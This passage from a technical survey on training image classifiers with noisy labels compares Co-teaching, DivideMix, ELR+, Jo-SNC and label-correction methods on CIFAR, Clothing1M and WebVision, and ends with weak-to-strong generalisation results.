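where τ is the noise rate. At 50% noise, the method keeps 75% of each batch in epoch 5 and 50% from epoch 10 onwards. The developer has to know the noise rate or estimate it from validation data.

The table compares Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with standard training and with a version of MentorNet that uses one network to apply the small-loss rule. Every changed label was replaced with a wrong one. Test accuracies are percentages, averaged over the last ten epochs.

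| Noise | Standard training | One network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 76.25 | 80.76 | 82.32 |
| 50% symmetric | 48.87 | 71.10 | 74.02 |
| 45% moved to the next class | 49.50 | 58.14 | 72.62 |

Under symmetric noise, most of the gain comes from the small-loss rule, and the second network adds two or three points. The second network adds more than 14 points when all the mislabelled examples in a class have the same wrong label. At 20% symmetric noise, loss correction with an estimated transition matrix did better than co-teaching, reaching 84.55% accuracy.

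On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, Han and colleagues obtained higher accuracy by setting τ somewhat above the true noise rate. Accuracy was 91.3% when they discarded half of each batch, 98.6% when they discarded 62.5%, and 79.4% when they discarded 75%.

Random variation between batches explains part of this. A batch of 128 images has 64 correct labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. When a batch has fewer than 64 correct labels, keeping 64 images means keeping some wrong ones. Even a perfect ranking would leave about 3.5% of the kept labels wrong overall. Keeping 48 images almost removes this problem, but keeping 32 presumably leaves the networks with too little to learn from.

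### DivideMix, step by step

Co-teaching learns nothing from the images it discards. DivideMix, by Li, Socher and Hoi, discards only their labels. It adapts MixMatch, an existing method for datasets in which only some of the images have labels. The procedure is:

1. Train two networks on all the given labels, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100. This is the warm-up.
2. Before each later epoch, calculate the loss of every training image and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses. Let w be the probability that an image belongs to the curve with the lower mean.
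3. Trust the label if w is at least 0.5 (0.6 at 90% noise), and otherwise treat it as suspect. Each network trains on the split that comes from the other network's losses.
4. For a trusted image, set the target to w × label + (1 − w) × prediction. The prediction is an average over two randomly altered versions of the image.
5. For a suspect image, discard the label and use the average prediction of both networks over two altered versions.
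6. Sharpen every target by squaring its entries and rescaling them to sum to 1.
7. Blend each image and its target with another from either part, as in mixup, and train on the blends. The loss is cross-entropy for blends that consist mainly of a trusted image and squared error for the others.

A further penalty discourages the networks from assigning every image to the same class. At test time, the method averages the two networks' predictions.

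When the noise is asymmetric, the networks soon become overconfident during the warm-up and most losses fall close to zero, so the two curves no longer separate correct labels from wrong ones. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore penalise confident predictions in this phase, which spreads the losses out.

Here is a small split with invented losses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the fitted curves have means of 0.2 and 0.8, the same standard deviation of 0.15, and equal shares of the images. Then w = 1 / (1 + exp(26.7 × (loss − 0.5))), which gives:

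| True class | Given label | Loss (invented) | w | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 0.10 | 1.00 | Trusted |
| Chicken | Chicken | 0.25 | 1.00 | Trusted |
| Chicken | Dog | 0.45 | 0.79 | Trusted |
| Dog | Dog | 0.55 | 0.21 | Suspect |
| Chicken | Dog | 0.90 | 0.00 | Suspect |

The split rejects the wrong label in the last row. If the two networks' average prediction for that image is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for cat, chicken and dog, sharpening gives a target of (0.02, 0.91, 0.07), so the image now helps the networks learn what chickens look like.

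The correctly labelled dog also loses its label, but this does little harm if the predictions are good. An average prediction of (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) becomes a target of (0.20, 0.02, 0.78), which still gives dog the highest probability.

Trusting a wrong label is worse. Suppose the network predicts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for the chicken with a loss of 0.45. Its target is (0.02, 0.13, 0.85) before sharpening and (0.00, 0.02, 0.98) after, so the network trains on the wrong label with almost full weight. Step 4 can soften the target when the label is doubtful, but it cannot correct the error, because a trusted label always gets at least half of the target.

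### Results at 80% and 90% noise

Li, Socher and Hoi compared DivideMix with other methods on CIFAR-10, using symmetric label noise, where the replacement label could be the same as the true one. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | 80% noise, best | 80% noise, last | 90% noise, best | 90% noise, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.9 | 26.1 | 42.7 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 71.6 | 46.7 | 52.2 | 43.9 |
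| Arazo and colleagues | 86.8 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 68.7 |
| DivideMix | 93.2 | 92.9 | 76.0 | 75.4 |

With the same type of network, ELR+ reached 91.1% at 80% noise and 75.2% at 90%, at epochs chosen on held-out images. Most published figures for these methods, including the 93.2% and 76.0% for DivideMix, come from the epoch that scored best on the test data. When its epochs are chosen that way too, ELR+ matches DivideMix at 80% noise and beats it at 90%, with 78.7%.

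DivideMix's accuracy falls by less than a percentage point between its best epoch and its last, so the choice of epoch matters much less for it than for cross-entropy. At 80% noise, DivideMix beats cross-entropy by 30 points at the best epoch and 67 at the last.

DivideMix's accuracy can depend on whether symmetric noise allows the randomly chosen new label to be the true one. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, excluding the true label lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 79.8%. It also reduces the share of correct labels from 28% to 20%. That is close to the 19% left by 90% noise when the true label is allowed, where accuracy was similar, at 76.0%. On CIFAR-100, excluding the true label hardly changes the share of correct labels, and accuracy at 80% noise was about 60% either way.

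### Better targets or added machinery?

DivideMix and ELR+ combine self-generated targets with several other techniques, so their accuracy alone doesn't show how much the targets contribute. Li, Socher and Hoi removed parts of DivideMix and recorded the best test accuracy in per cent:

| Version | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.2 | 76.0 | 31.5 |
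| Two networks in training, one at test time | 93.0 | 75.5 | 29.9 |
| One network throughout | 92.6 | 74.3 | 27.7 |
| Without refining trusted labels | 93.0 | 73.7 | 26.9 |
| One network with the original MixMatch | 89.7 | 70.1 | 25.0 |

The second network is meant to prevent confirmation bias. But when only one network makes the test predictions, training with a second adds just 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise and 1.2 at 90%. The simplest version, in which one network splits its own data, still reaches 89.7%. This is 18 points more than mixup alone, so splitting the data and predicting new labels accounts for much of the gain.

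The ablation of ELR+ is more revealing because it starts from plain ELR. ELR+ adds mixup and a second network, with each network's predictions serving as targets for the other. It also adds weight averaging, in which the targets come from a copy of the network whose parameters are running averages. Liu and colleagues tested these additions on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise in which a new label could equal the true one (test accuracy in per cent):

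| Networks | Mixup | Weight averaging | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | No | 90.8 | 72.5 |
| One | No | Yes | 92.1 | 76.5 |
| One | Yes | No | 91.1 | 81.4 |
| One | Yes | Yes | 93.0 | 87.2 |
| Two | No | No | 91.9 | 73.5 |
| Two | Yes | Yes | 93.7 | 88.6 |

At 40% noise, most of the gain over cross-entropy comes from the self-generated targets. Cross-entropy reached 81.9% in the same work, plain ELR scored about 9 points higher, and all the additions together contributed another 3. At 80% noise, the additions contributed 16 points. Plain ELR gained 19 points over the 53.8% that Liu and colleagues list for cross-entropy, but only 10 over the 62.9% baseline from the DivideMix comparison.

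Mixup helps about as much with self-generated targets as without them. At 80% noise it added 8.9 points to ELR's accuracy, and in the DivideMix comparison it added 8.7 points to cross-entropy's at the best epoch. At that epoch mixup alone reached 71.6%, almost the same as plain ELR, but its accuracy fell to 46.7% by the end of training. The effect of weight averaging is harder to separate from that of the targets, because it works partly by improving them.

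Neither study gave standard training the same additions or the same amount of computation. Both methods train two networks, which roughly doubles the computation, and DivideMix spends further time on splitting and blending. On CIFAR-10, running and updating its networks with the prepared blends took only 12.5 of the 46 seconds needed per epoch. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gains, since longer standard training mostly leads to more memorisation. In ELR+, the second network adds only 1.4 points at 80% noise once the other two additions are in place, so a developer could leave it out with little loss of accuracy.

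### Checking predictions and consulting neighbours

A method that discards suspect labels needs good predictions to replace them. Fan and Li score the label and the prediction separately, so an image can be given little weight when both look unreliable. They added this scoring to RoLR, a method that mixes labels with the predictions of two networks, and tested it on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. For mislabelled images whose labels looked suspect, the accuracy of the predicted labels rose from 72.9% to 84.7%.

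Test accuracy rose much less, from 74.7% to 76.2%, and the separate check on the prediction contributed little to this gain. When Fan and Li changed only the weight on the prediction, test accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.1%. Adding their method to DivideMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise from 92.9% to 93.5%.

Similar images offer another check on a label. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, score how well each label matches the network's prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method, Jo-SNC, trusts a label in either of two cases:

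- Its own score exceeds a threshold for its class.
- The ten images with the most similar features all have the same label, and their average score exceeds the threshold.

The thresholds are running averages of each class's scores, so the method doesn't need to know the noise rate or select a fixed share of each batch. For most of the remaining images, it trains the network on predictions from a weight-averaged copy of itself. If the predictions for two altered versions of an image differ strongly, the image may belong to none of the classes, so the network learns only not to predict the least likely class for that image. Another loss term moves each prediction towards those for similar images.

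On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, where a replacement label could match the true one, Jo-SNC reached 43.5% accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs. The next best method reached 35.2% and standard training 4.4%. Sun and colleagues used a small seven-layer network and did not include DivideMix in this comparison. DivideMix had reached a final accuracy of 59.6% with a larger network, so the results do not show which of the two methods is better.

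The neighbour rule for trusting labels probably contributed little to this result. At 80% noise on 100 classes, only 20.8% of the labels are correct. Even if all ten neighbours of a correctly labelled image belong to its true class, the chance that they all have the correct label is 0.208¹⁰, or less than one in a million. At 20% noise, that chance is about 11%. The gain at high noise more likely came from the predicted labels and the extra loss terms.

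Neighbours can also be misleading if the network has learned its features from wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Fan and Li compared the features of each mislabelled image with the average features for its given label and for its true class. The features were closer to the wrong label's average for 29% of these images in the first block of layers and 99.7% in the fourth. Jo-SNC is designed to limit this with a loss term that uses no labels and trains the network to recognise altered versions of the same image.

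### Learning corrections from clean images

If some clean images are available, a network can learn how to correct labels. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, used 5,000 of them on CIFAR-10. The difficulty is that these images have only correct labels, while learning a correction requires examples of noisy labels and what they should have been. The method creates such examples itself:

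1. Train a classifier with two output layers, one on the current corrected labels and one on the original noisy labels.
2. Run the second output layer on the clean images to predict which noisy labels they would have received.
3. Train a small correction network to recover the true label of each clean image from this simulated noisy label and the classifier's features.
4. Apply the correction network to the noisy training set.
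5. Set each target to a weighted average of the original label and all corrections so far. Choose the weights that work best on a held-out fifth of the clean images.

The classifier trains on the new targets for a few epochs before the cycle repeats. At 60% symmetric noise, it finished training at 84.6% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for cross-entropy training. The description of the noise is inconsistent about whether a randomly assigned label could be the true one. At their best epochs, the two methods were only three points apart, at 85.5% and 82.5%. L2B is a fairer comparison because it also uses clean images, and it finished at 80.2%.

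Averaging over past corrections helps most when clean images are scarce. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise and 1,000 clean images, final accuracy was 43.5% with averaging and 21.5% when each target was only the latest correction. With 5,000 clean images, the accuracies were 50.7% and 47.1%.

Lin and colleagues prove that, with ideal weights, the averaged targets have an expected loss no higher than that of the original labels or of any single correction. In practice, the method estimates the weights from at most 1,000 held-out images, so it can still give a poor correction too much weight.

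### Finding wrong labels after training

All of these methods work during training. A developer who takes over a finished model can't use the small-loss rule, because the model may already have memorised the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues found that such a model's gradients still contain evidence of the errors.

Fitting a label makes its gradient smaller, but leaves much of the pattern across the parameters intact. Suppose the gradient has sizes of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 for three parameters before the model fits the label, and 0.009, 0.003 and 0 afterwards. Dividing each size by their sum gives (0.75, 0.25, 0) in both cases. The test for wrong labels uses these patterns as follows:

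1. Calculate the pattern for each training image with its given label, and average the patterns of all images that have the same label.
2. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the image's pattern.
3. Recalculate the pattern as if the image had that class as its label.
4. Flag the given label if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fits the given one. The fit is the similarity to the class's own average minus the highest similarity to any other average.

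Li, Fan and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, where 58.4% of the labels in the sample were wrong. After 40 epochs, the model's predictions disagreed with only 1.9% of the labels, but the gradient test flagged 54.8%. The gradient test also worked on human labels. Across 22 noisy image settings, retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy by 11.5 points on average.

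The gradient test is less useful to a developer who has kept an early copy of the model. After two epochs, the same model's predictions disagreed with 61.0% of the labels, which is close to the true share of wrong labels.

An older method, confident learning, finds more of the wrong labels than the gradient test. It trains four more networks, each on three quarters of the data, so that every image gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on its label. Across 11 noisy settings, the number of labels it flagged was 93% of the number that were wrong, compared with 74% for the gradient test. However, 85% of its flags were correct, compared with 94%, and it took about 23 minutes instead of 14 seconds.

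The image models in these tests had all been pretrained on ImageNet, so they had useful features before they saw any wrong labels. The gradient test may work less well on a network that has learned all its features from noisy data.

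## Label errors that are not random, and other ways self-generated targets fail

A prediction can be more accurate than the label it replaces because it draws on the labels of many similar images, and random errors in those labels mostly cancel. But when similar images share an error, the prediction can repeat it. For example, if annotators label 60% of the cats of one breed as dogs, a good learner predicts dog for that breed, and training on its predictions raises the share of wrong targets for these cats from 60% to 100%.

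More data makes this worse. A majority vote over the labels of 5 such cats gives "dog" 68% of the time, rising to 85% with 25 cats and 98% with 101. From the labels alone, we also can't distinguish this breed from a breed of dog that annotators often mistake for cats, so correcting the labels requires other information.

### The true label must be the most common one

When the noise depends only on the true class, the average label of class i approaches row i of the transition matrix T. Averaging therefore recovers the true class only if

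Tᵢᵢ > Tᵢⱼ for every other class j

Under symmetric noise that excludes the true label, this means 1 − η > η/(C − 1), so the noise rate η must be below 90% with ten classes and below 99% with 100. If all the wrong labels in a class are the same, the limit is 50%, so Baygorrea and Gomes kept this kind of noise below 50% in their experiments.

When errors depend on the image, the condition must hold for every group of images that the network treats as similar. Suppose annotators mislabel 60% of the cats of one breed, which makes up 10% of all cats, and label every other cat correctly. Only 6% of the cat labels are wrong, so the class as a whole is far from the limit, but the network still misclassifies every cat of that breed.

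### Asymmetric noise on either side of the limit

Early-learning regularisation works well under the usual asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-10 at a 40% noise rate, Liu and colleagues report test accuracy of 80.11% for cross-entropy and 90.12% for their method. This 10-point gain is larger than the 7-point gain at 40% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 at the same asymmetric rate, cross-entropy reached 42.7% and early-learning regularisation 73.3%, slightly below the 74.2% it reached at a 10% rate.

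This is still a mild case. Only about 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, and 60% of the labels within each affected class are still correct. The errors also don't depend on what each picture looks like, so no recognisable group of trucks or cats has mostly wrong labels.

Asymmetric noise removes the protection of some robust losses. On CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy by five points at 40% symmetric noise, but at 40% asymmetric noise it scored 76.7%, three points below ordinary cross-entropy. The argument for such losses relies on wrong labels being spread evenly over the classes.

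Lin and colleagues tested above and below the 50% limit on CIFAR-10. All the methods in the table except cross-entropy also used 5,000 correctly labelled images. MW-Net uses them to learn how much weight to give each training example. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | 40%, best | 40%, last | 60%, best | 60%, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.0 | 79.9 | 72.0 | 70.2 |
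| MW-Net | 91.3 | 87.2 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| L2B | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Lin and colleagues | 92.7 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 |

At a 40% noise rate, the network trained with cross-entropy lost ten points of accuracy between its best epoch and its last, which is the usual damage from memorisation. At 60%, it lost only two points after the best epoch, but its best accuracy was 18 points lower than at 40%. Early stopping can't help much at 60%, because the network learns the wrong class as part of the general pattern. Under symmetric noise, the same increase in the noise rate lowered the best accuracy by only five points.

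The two methods that use clean images to choose or correct the targets lost little accuracy at 60%. MW-Net, which only reweights the given labels, did worse than cross-entropy. A few hundred correct labels per class are evidently enough to detect that two classes have been confused, if the method can change the target.

Predictions from networks that never saw an image's label don't solve the problem either. Confident learning uses such predictions to find wrong labels. When Li, Fan and colleagues changed 40% of CIFAR-100 labels to a related class, only 56% of the labels the method flagged were wrong, compared with an average of 85% in their tests with symmetric, human and web noise. Holding out an image prevents the network from memorising its label, but the network still learns the same confusion from the other images.

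*DivideMix*, which discards suspect labels and predicts new ones, can also do badly here. Fan and Li list its accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 52.3% with 40% of labels moved to a paired class, compared with 74.2% with 50% symmetric noise. Liu and colleagues obtained 72.1% with 40% asymmetric noise, but that figure is from the best epoch. Some of the difference between the 52.3% and 72.1% results may come from the choice of epoch or from which classes the experimenters paired.

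In Lin and colleagues' experiments, label noise that depended on the image harmed standard training more than symmetric noise did. On CIFAR-10 with a 40% noise rate, training with cross-entropy ended at 54.5% accuracy under image-dependent noise, compared with 71.3% under symmetric noise. Their label correction method, which used 5,000 clean images, ended at 91.1%.

### Labels from human annotators

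Artificial noise can only imitate human mistakes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected real ones by paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. Researchers can count the errors exactly because the original labels are known.

CIFAR-10N has several versions, all built from the labels that three workers gave each CIFAR-10 image. A single worker's labels are wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduces this to 9.0%. The "worst" version uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which makes 40.2% of its labels wrong. Workers made all of these errors, but no ordinary labelling process would select them this way. CIFAR-100N has one worker's label per image, and 40.2% are wrong.

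The workers tended to make mistakes on the same images. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have left at most 8.3% of the labels wrong, but it left 9.0% wrong. At least one label would have been wrong for 44% of the images, but the actual figure was 40.2%. Wei, Zhu and colleagues also grouped each class's images by their features and found clearly different patterns of error between the groups.

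In CIFAR-10N, the most confused pair is trucks and automobiles, which are confused about 25% to 30% of the time, so the correct label is usually still the most common one for each class. But in CIFAR-100N, pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars received one particular wrong label more often than the correct one.

Some of these "errors" are also debatable. When a picture shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is flatfish, but workers tended to choose man, which is also one of the 100 classes. A network can't infer from the picture which object the dataset's creators meant to label.

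The table gives test accuracies, in per cent, from Wei, Zhu and colleagues, who used ResNet-34 for every method. Co-teaching+ is a later variant of Co-teaching.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 87.8 | 77.7 | 76.7 | 55.5 |
| Co-teaching+ | 92.4 | 90.6 | 83.3 | 71.0 | 57.9 |
| ELR+ | 95.4 | 94.8 | 91.1 | 78.6 | 66.7 |
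| DivideMix | 95.4 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 76.9 | 71.1 |

With 40% wrong human labels on CIFAR-10, DivideMix came within half a percentage point of the accuracy of a network trained with cross-entropy on clean labels, but on CIFAR-100 it was more than five points short.

To isolate the effect of human error, the researchers also generated artificial noise with the same transition matrix as the human labels. On the worst CIFAR-10 labels, a network trained with cross-entropy was 9.0 points less accurate with the human errors than with the artificial ones. The difference was 0.3 points for DivideMix, and early-learning regularisation did 1.6 points better with the human errors. Wei, Zhu and colleagues found that networks memorised human errors more readily. These errors fall on ambiguous pictures, which makes them easier to fit. Methods that limit memorisation avoid most of this extra damage as long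 as the true class still leads.

On CIFAR-100N, the artificial noise was hardly easier for any method than the human label errors. Many of the 100 classes are closely related, so even class-dependent noise contains most of the difficult confusions.

Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet does not prevent memorisation. Li, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned two such networks for 40 epochs, and both fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong human labels. Early learning still occurred. After two epochs, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one 98% of the time on the worst CIFAR-10 labels and 93% of the time on CIFAR-100N. By epoch 40, these figures had fallen to 76% and 80%.

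Their gradient test uses a trained model to look for wrong labels, and most of those it missed were easily confused with the true label. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the wrong labels from an unrelated class, but only 28% of those from a class in the same group as the true one.

### Photographs from the web

On Clothing1M, where about 38.5% of the labels are wrong, Liu and colleagues compared methods that all started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Cross-entropy reached 69.10%, early-learning regularisation 72.87%, DivideMix 74.76% and ELR+ 74.81%. These gains are much smaller than those on CIFAR at similar shares of wrong labels:

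| Dataset | Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | DivideMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 45% | 79.4 | 94.6 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 77.7 | 92.6 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 50% | 46.7 | 74.6 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.5 | 71.1 | 15.6 |
| Clothing1M | 38.5% | 69.1 | 74.8 | 5.7 |

The comparison is rough because the rows use different networks and training recipes. In the symmetric rows, a new label could also equal the true one, and the accuracies come from the best epoch. Still, the gain on CIFAR-100 falls by almost half when human errors replace symmetric ones, and the gain is smallest on Clothing1M.

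Higher accuracy was possible on Clothing1M. Lin and colleagues reached 80.23% with the dataset's clean images, 11 points above their cross-entropy baseline, and 78.17% with a tenth of those images. The best 2026 result without clean images is 77.6%, which Fan and Li reached by scoring labels and predictions separately on top of DivideMix. They caution that their Clothing1M comparison mixes evaluation protocols.

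WebVision contains 2.4 million images that its creators found by searching Google and Flickr for the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Most experiments use only the first 50 classes of the Google part, or about 66,000 images. Its noise rate is uncertain. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of 20%, while *ChronoSelect* (2025) puts it at about 30%.

| Method | WebVision test images | ImageNet test images |
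|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 76.3 | 68.7 |
| ELR+ | 77.8 | 70.3 |
| DivideMix | 77.3 | 75.2 |
| ChronoSelect | 80.3 | 77.6 |
| DISC with Fan and Li's scoring | 80.4 | 78.3 |

ELR+ is slightly ahead of DivideMix on WebVision's own test images but five points behind on ImageNet's. ELR+ may have retained more of the patterns typical of web search results, which the WebVision test images share. The two recent methods in the last rows gained only about three points on WebVision over the best result from 2020. ChronoSelect did so without pretraining on ImageNet.

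Gains can be much larger when the classes are hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues compared methods on web photographs of aircraft models, bird species and car models, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Average accuracy was 61.9% for standard training, 78.2% for self-adaptive training, 80.4% for both Co-teaching and DivideMix, and 87.1% for their own method, Jo-SNC. Most figures for the other methods come from earlier publications, so an undertrained baseline may explain part of the 25-point gain over standard training.

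Co-teaching probably does so well there because web searches also return pictures that belong to none of the classes. No label or prediction can be right for such a picture, so discarding it is the best option. Sun and colleagues imitated this by relabelling the images of 20 CIFAR-100 classes with labels from the other 80. With 20% symmetric noise added, Co-teaching raised accuracy from 29.4% to 60.4%. On the full 100 classes, where every image had a true class, Co-teaching raised accuracy only from 35.1% to 43.7%.

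### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them, so methods that check predictions by their confidence can miss these mistakes.

Fan and Li's results show where such a check works. The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) of RoLR's predicted labels, with and without their separate check, for mislabelled images whose given labels looked suspect.

| Dataset | RoLR | With separate check |
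|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 76.5 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 42.4 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100N | 59.7 | 60.4 |

The check improved the targets by more than 11 points under symmetric noise but by less than one point on CIFAR-100N, where two in five predictions remained wrong. Many of the confident predictions there repeat the annotators' confusions.

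The remedy is evidence that does not come from the noisy labels, such as the small clean set in Lin and colleagues' experiments. A model pretrained on pictures and their captions can also provide it, by comparing an image with the name of its labelled class. *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024) found that this identified wrong labels better than the small-loss rule, especially with severe noise or closely related classes. However, the highest accuracy in its Clothing1M comparison was 72.44%, below what DivideMix had reached. A pretrained model also makes systematic errors, although they are less likely to match those of the annotators.

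### Rare images with correct labels

Methods that suppress memorisation can also lose correct labels on unusual images. Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why this harms generalisation. Many datasets are long-tailed, meaning they contain many small groups of similar images. Many of these groups appear only once in the training set, so that one label is the only information the learner has about the group.

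In Feldman's model, a learner that fails to fit k of these single examples has an expected error higher than the best possible by at least

τ × k

where τ is the average share of all images that belong to a group seen exactly once. For long-tailed data, τ is of the order of 1/n, with n training images. If n is 50,000, τ is 1/n and the learner ignores 2,500 such labels, it loses at least 5 percentage points of accuracy.

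In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) scored each training example by how much more often networks predicted its label when trained with the example than without it. Removing high-scoring examples lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet more than removing the same number of random examples. Many of the high-scoring examples therefore had useful labels, even though the networks had to memorise them.

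Label noise changes the calculation but does not always reverse it. Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong, and the model's own guess is right for a share a of the rare images. If the two kinds of error are independent, a label that contradicts the guess is more likely to be right than the guess when

1 − η > a

If a model recognises half of the rare images, their labels are more likely to be correct than its predictions at 10% noise, but less likely at 60%. A method that always uses the model's prediction over the label for high-loss images therefore makes the wrong choice when labels are mostly reliable.

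Li, Fan and colleagues tried their gradient test on 1,000 species of plants and animals with 50 training images each. When 40% of the labels were changed to a related species, 84% of the labels the test flagged were wrong. It found only half of the wrong labels, and it also flagged roughly 1,900 correct ones, about 6% of all the correct labels. Discarding every flagged image would remove correctly labelled images from species that already have few.

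It is safer to send the flagged images to an expert, who can confirm the label of an unusual picture. In the species experiment, the expert would have to check about 12,000 of the 50,000 images. If that costs too much, the method can use thresholds that differ by class, as in Jo-SNC, so that it doesn't reject a hard class merely because its losses are high. These thresholds don't help with an unusual image in an easy class.

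### When the labels are nearly clean

Self-distillation in regression increases the error when there is little noise to remove, and image classifiers can lose accuracy in a similar way. With clean CIFAR-100 labels, Co-teaching+ scored 71.0%, compared with 76.7% for cross-entropy. DivideMix and ELR+ did not lose accuracy in the same comparison. On clean CIFAR-10 labels, both beat cross-entropy by more than two points, probably because they use mixup and a second network.

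Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, reported a much worse result for DivideMix. Imperfect classifiers had produced the CIFAR-10 labels they used, and 10.8% of the labels were wrong. Standard training reached 84.4% accuracy, Co-teaching 85.6% and DivideMix 69.2%.

A poor match between DivideMix's settings and this experiment seems the more likely reason. Low noise is an unlikely one, because DivideMix was still behind standard training with 47.8% of the labels wrong (57.8% against 63.3%), and it scored 95.0% with 9% human error in the comparison by Wei, Zhu and colleagues. The result shows that a complicated method can lose 15 points when something in the set-up is wrong.

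Islam and colleagues also created labels by blurring or otherwise degrading each picture and recording how several classifiers labelled it. The errors then tended to fall into a few classes. The classifiers labelled many different objects as cats when the blur was severe, and many as frogs when the pixel noise was severe. In some of these settings, Co-teaching and DivideMix failed in ways that they did not when the classifiers had labelled undamaged pictures with similar error rates.

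A developer can limit the risk by estimating the noise before choosing a method, for example from the share of labels that differ from a model's predictions early in training. However, this early count can make clean data look noisy. Li, Fan and colleagues tested a pretrained network on clean CIFAR-100, and after two epochs its predictions differed from 8.8% of the labels. The gradient test flagged only 1.0% in the finished model. When the researchers removed the flagged examples from clean datasets and retrained, accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points.

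The other safeguard is to also train an ordinary cross-entropy model and compare the two models on held-out noisy labels. A 15-point loss would show up under almost any kind of noise.

### Settings that need clean labels to choose

Many published results depend on settings that a developer with only noisy labels could not have chosen in the same way. Jo-SNC does not take the noise rate as an input, but Sun and colleagues used different values for one of its threshold settings at 20%, 50% and 80% symmetric noise. They also varied label smoothing strength between 0.3 and 0.8 across datasets. Researchers can tune their methods on the clean validation images that come with Clothing1M, an option that users of a new web dataset do not have.

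Tuning on clean labels affects comparisons between methods, because those with more settings gain more from it. It also uses clean images that the developer could have used to correct the labels directly, which the results of Lin and colleagues suggest is worth several points on Clothing1M. A method tuned on clean images should therefore be compared with methods that train on them.

Noisy validation data is often good enough for choosing ordinary settings such as the learning rate. Li, Fan and colleagues chose theirs using a noisy tenth of the training set as validation data, for both human and symmetric noise. When one class is often mistaken for another, a few hundred checked labels from the confused classes would be more useful than a larger noisy set.

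### Learning from a weaker model

Labels that come from another model also contain systematic errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a weak model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a stronger pretrained model on those labels. They then measured what share of the accuracy gap the strong model recovered, where 0% means it did no better than the weak model and 100% means it did as well as when trained on true labels.

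In the image experiment, the weak model was AlexNet, which classified 56.6% of ImageNet test images correctly. The strong models were two networks that had learned their features without labels, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on those features.

| Strong model | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on true labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
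| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat their teacher, so they did not simply copy its errors. The larger network was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its gap, and it remained more than ten points below the accuracy its features allowed. By contrast, when 40% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong at random, the best methods come close to the accuracy of training on clean labels.

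On language tasks, Burns and colleagues supervised GPT-4 with a model at the level of GPT-2, and plain training recovered about half of the gap. They then added a loss term that favours the strong model's own predictions:

L = (1 − α) × (cross-entropy with the weak label) + α × (cross-entropy with the student's top class)

This has the same form as hard bootstrapping, with a weight of 1 − α on the given label. The researchers raised α gradually at the start of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students, and adjusted the cut-off between classes so that the student could not put every example in one class. With this term, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

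Such a high weight on predictions would ruin a network that starts from random parameters, but a pretrained model already has features that separate the classes, so it is more often right when it disagrees with the weak labels. If the strong model makes the same mistake as the weak model, the extra term reinforces that mistake.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) later derived how much a student can gain, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their result covers regression with squared error. It assumes that the possible students form a convex set, meaning that any average of two possible students is also possible, and that this set contains the true function. The student that best fits the weak labels then satisfies

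student's error ≤ weak model's error − disagreement between the two

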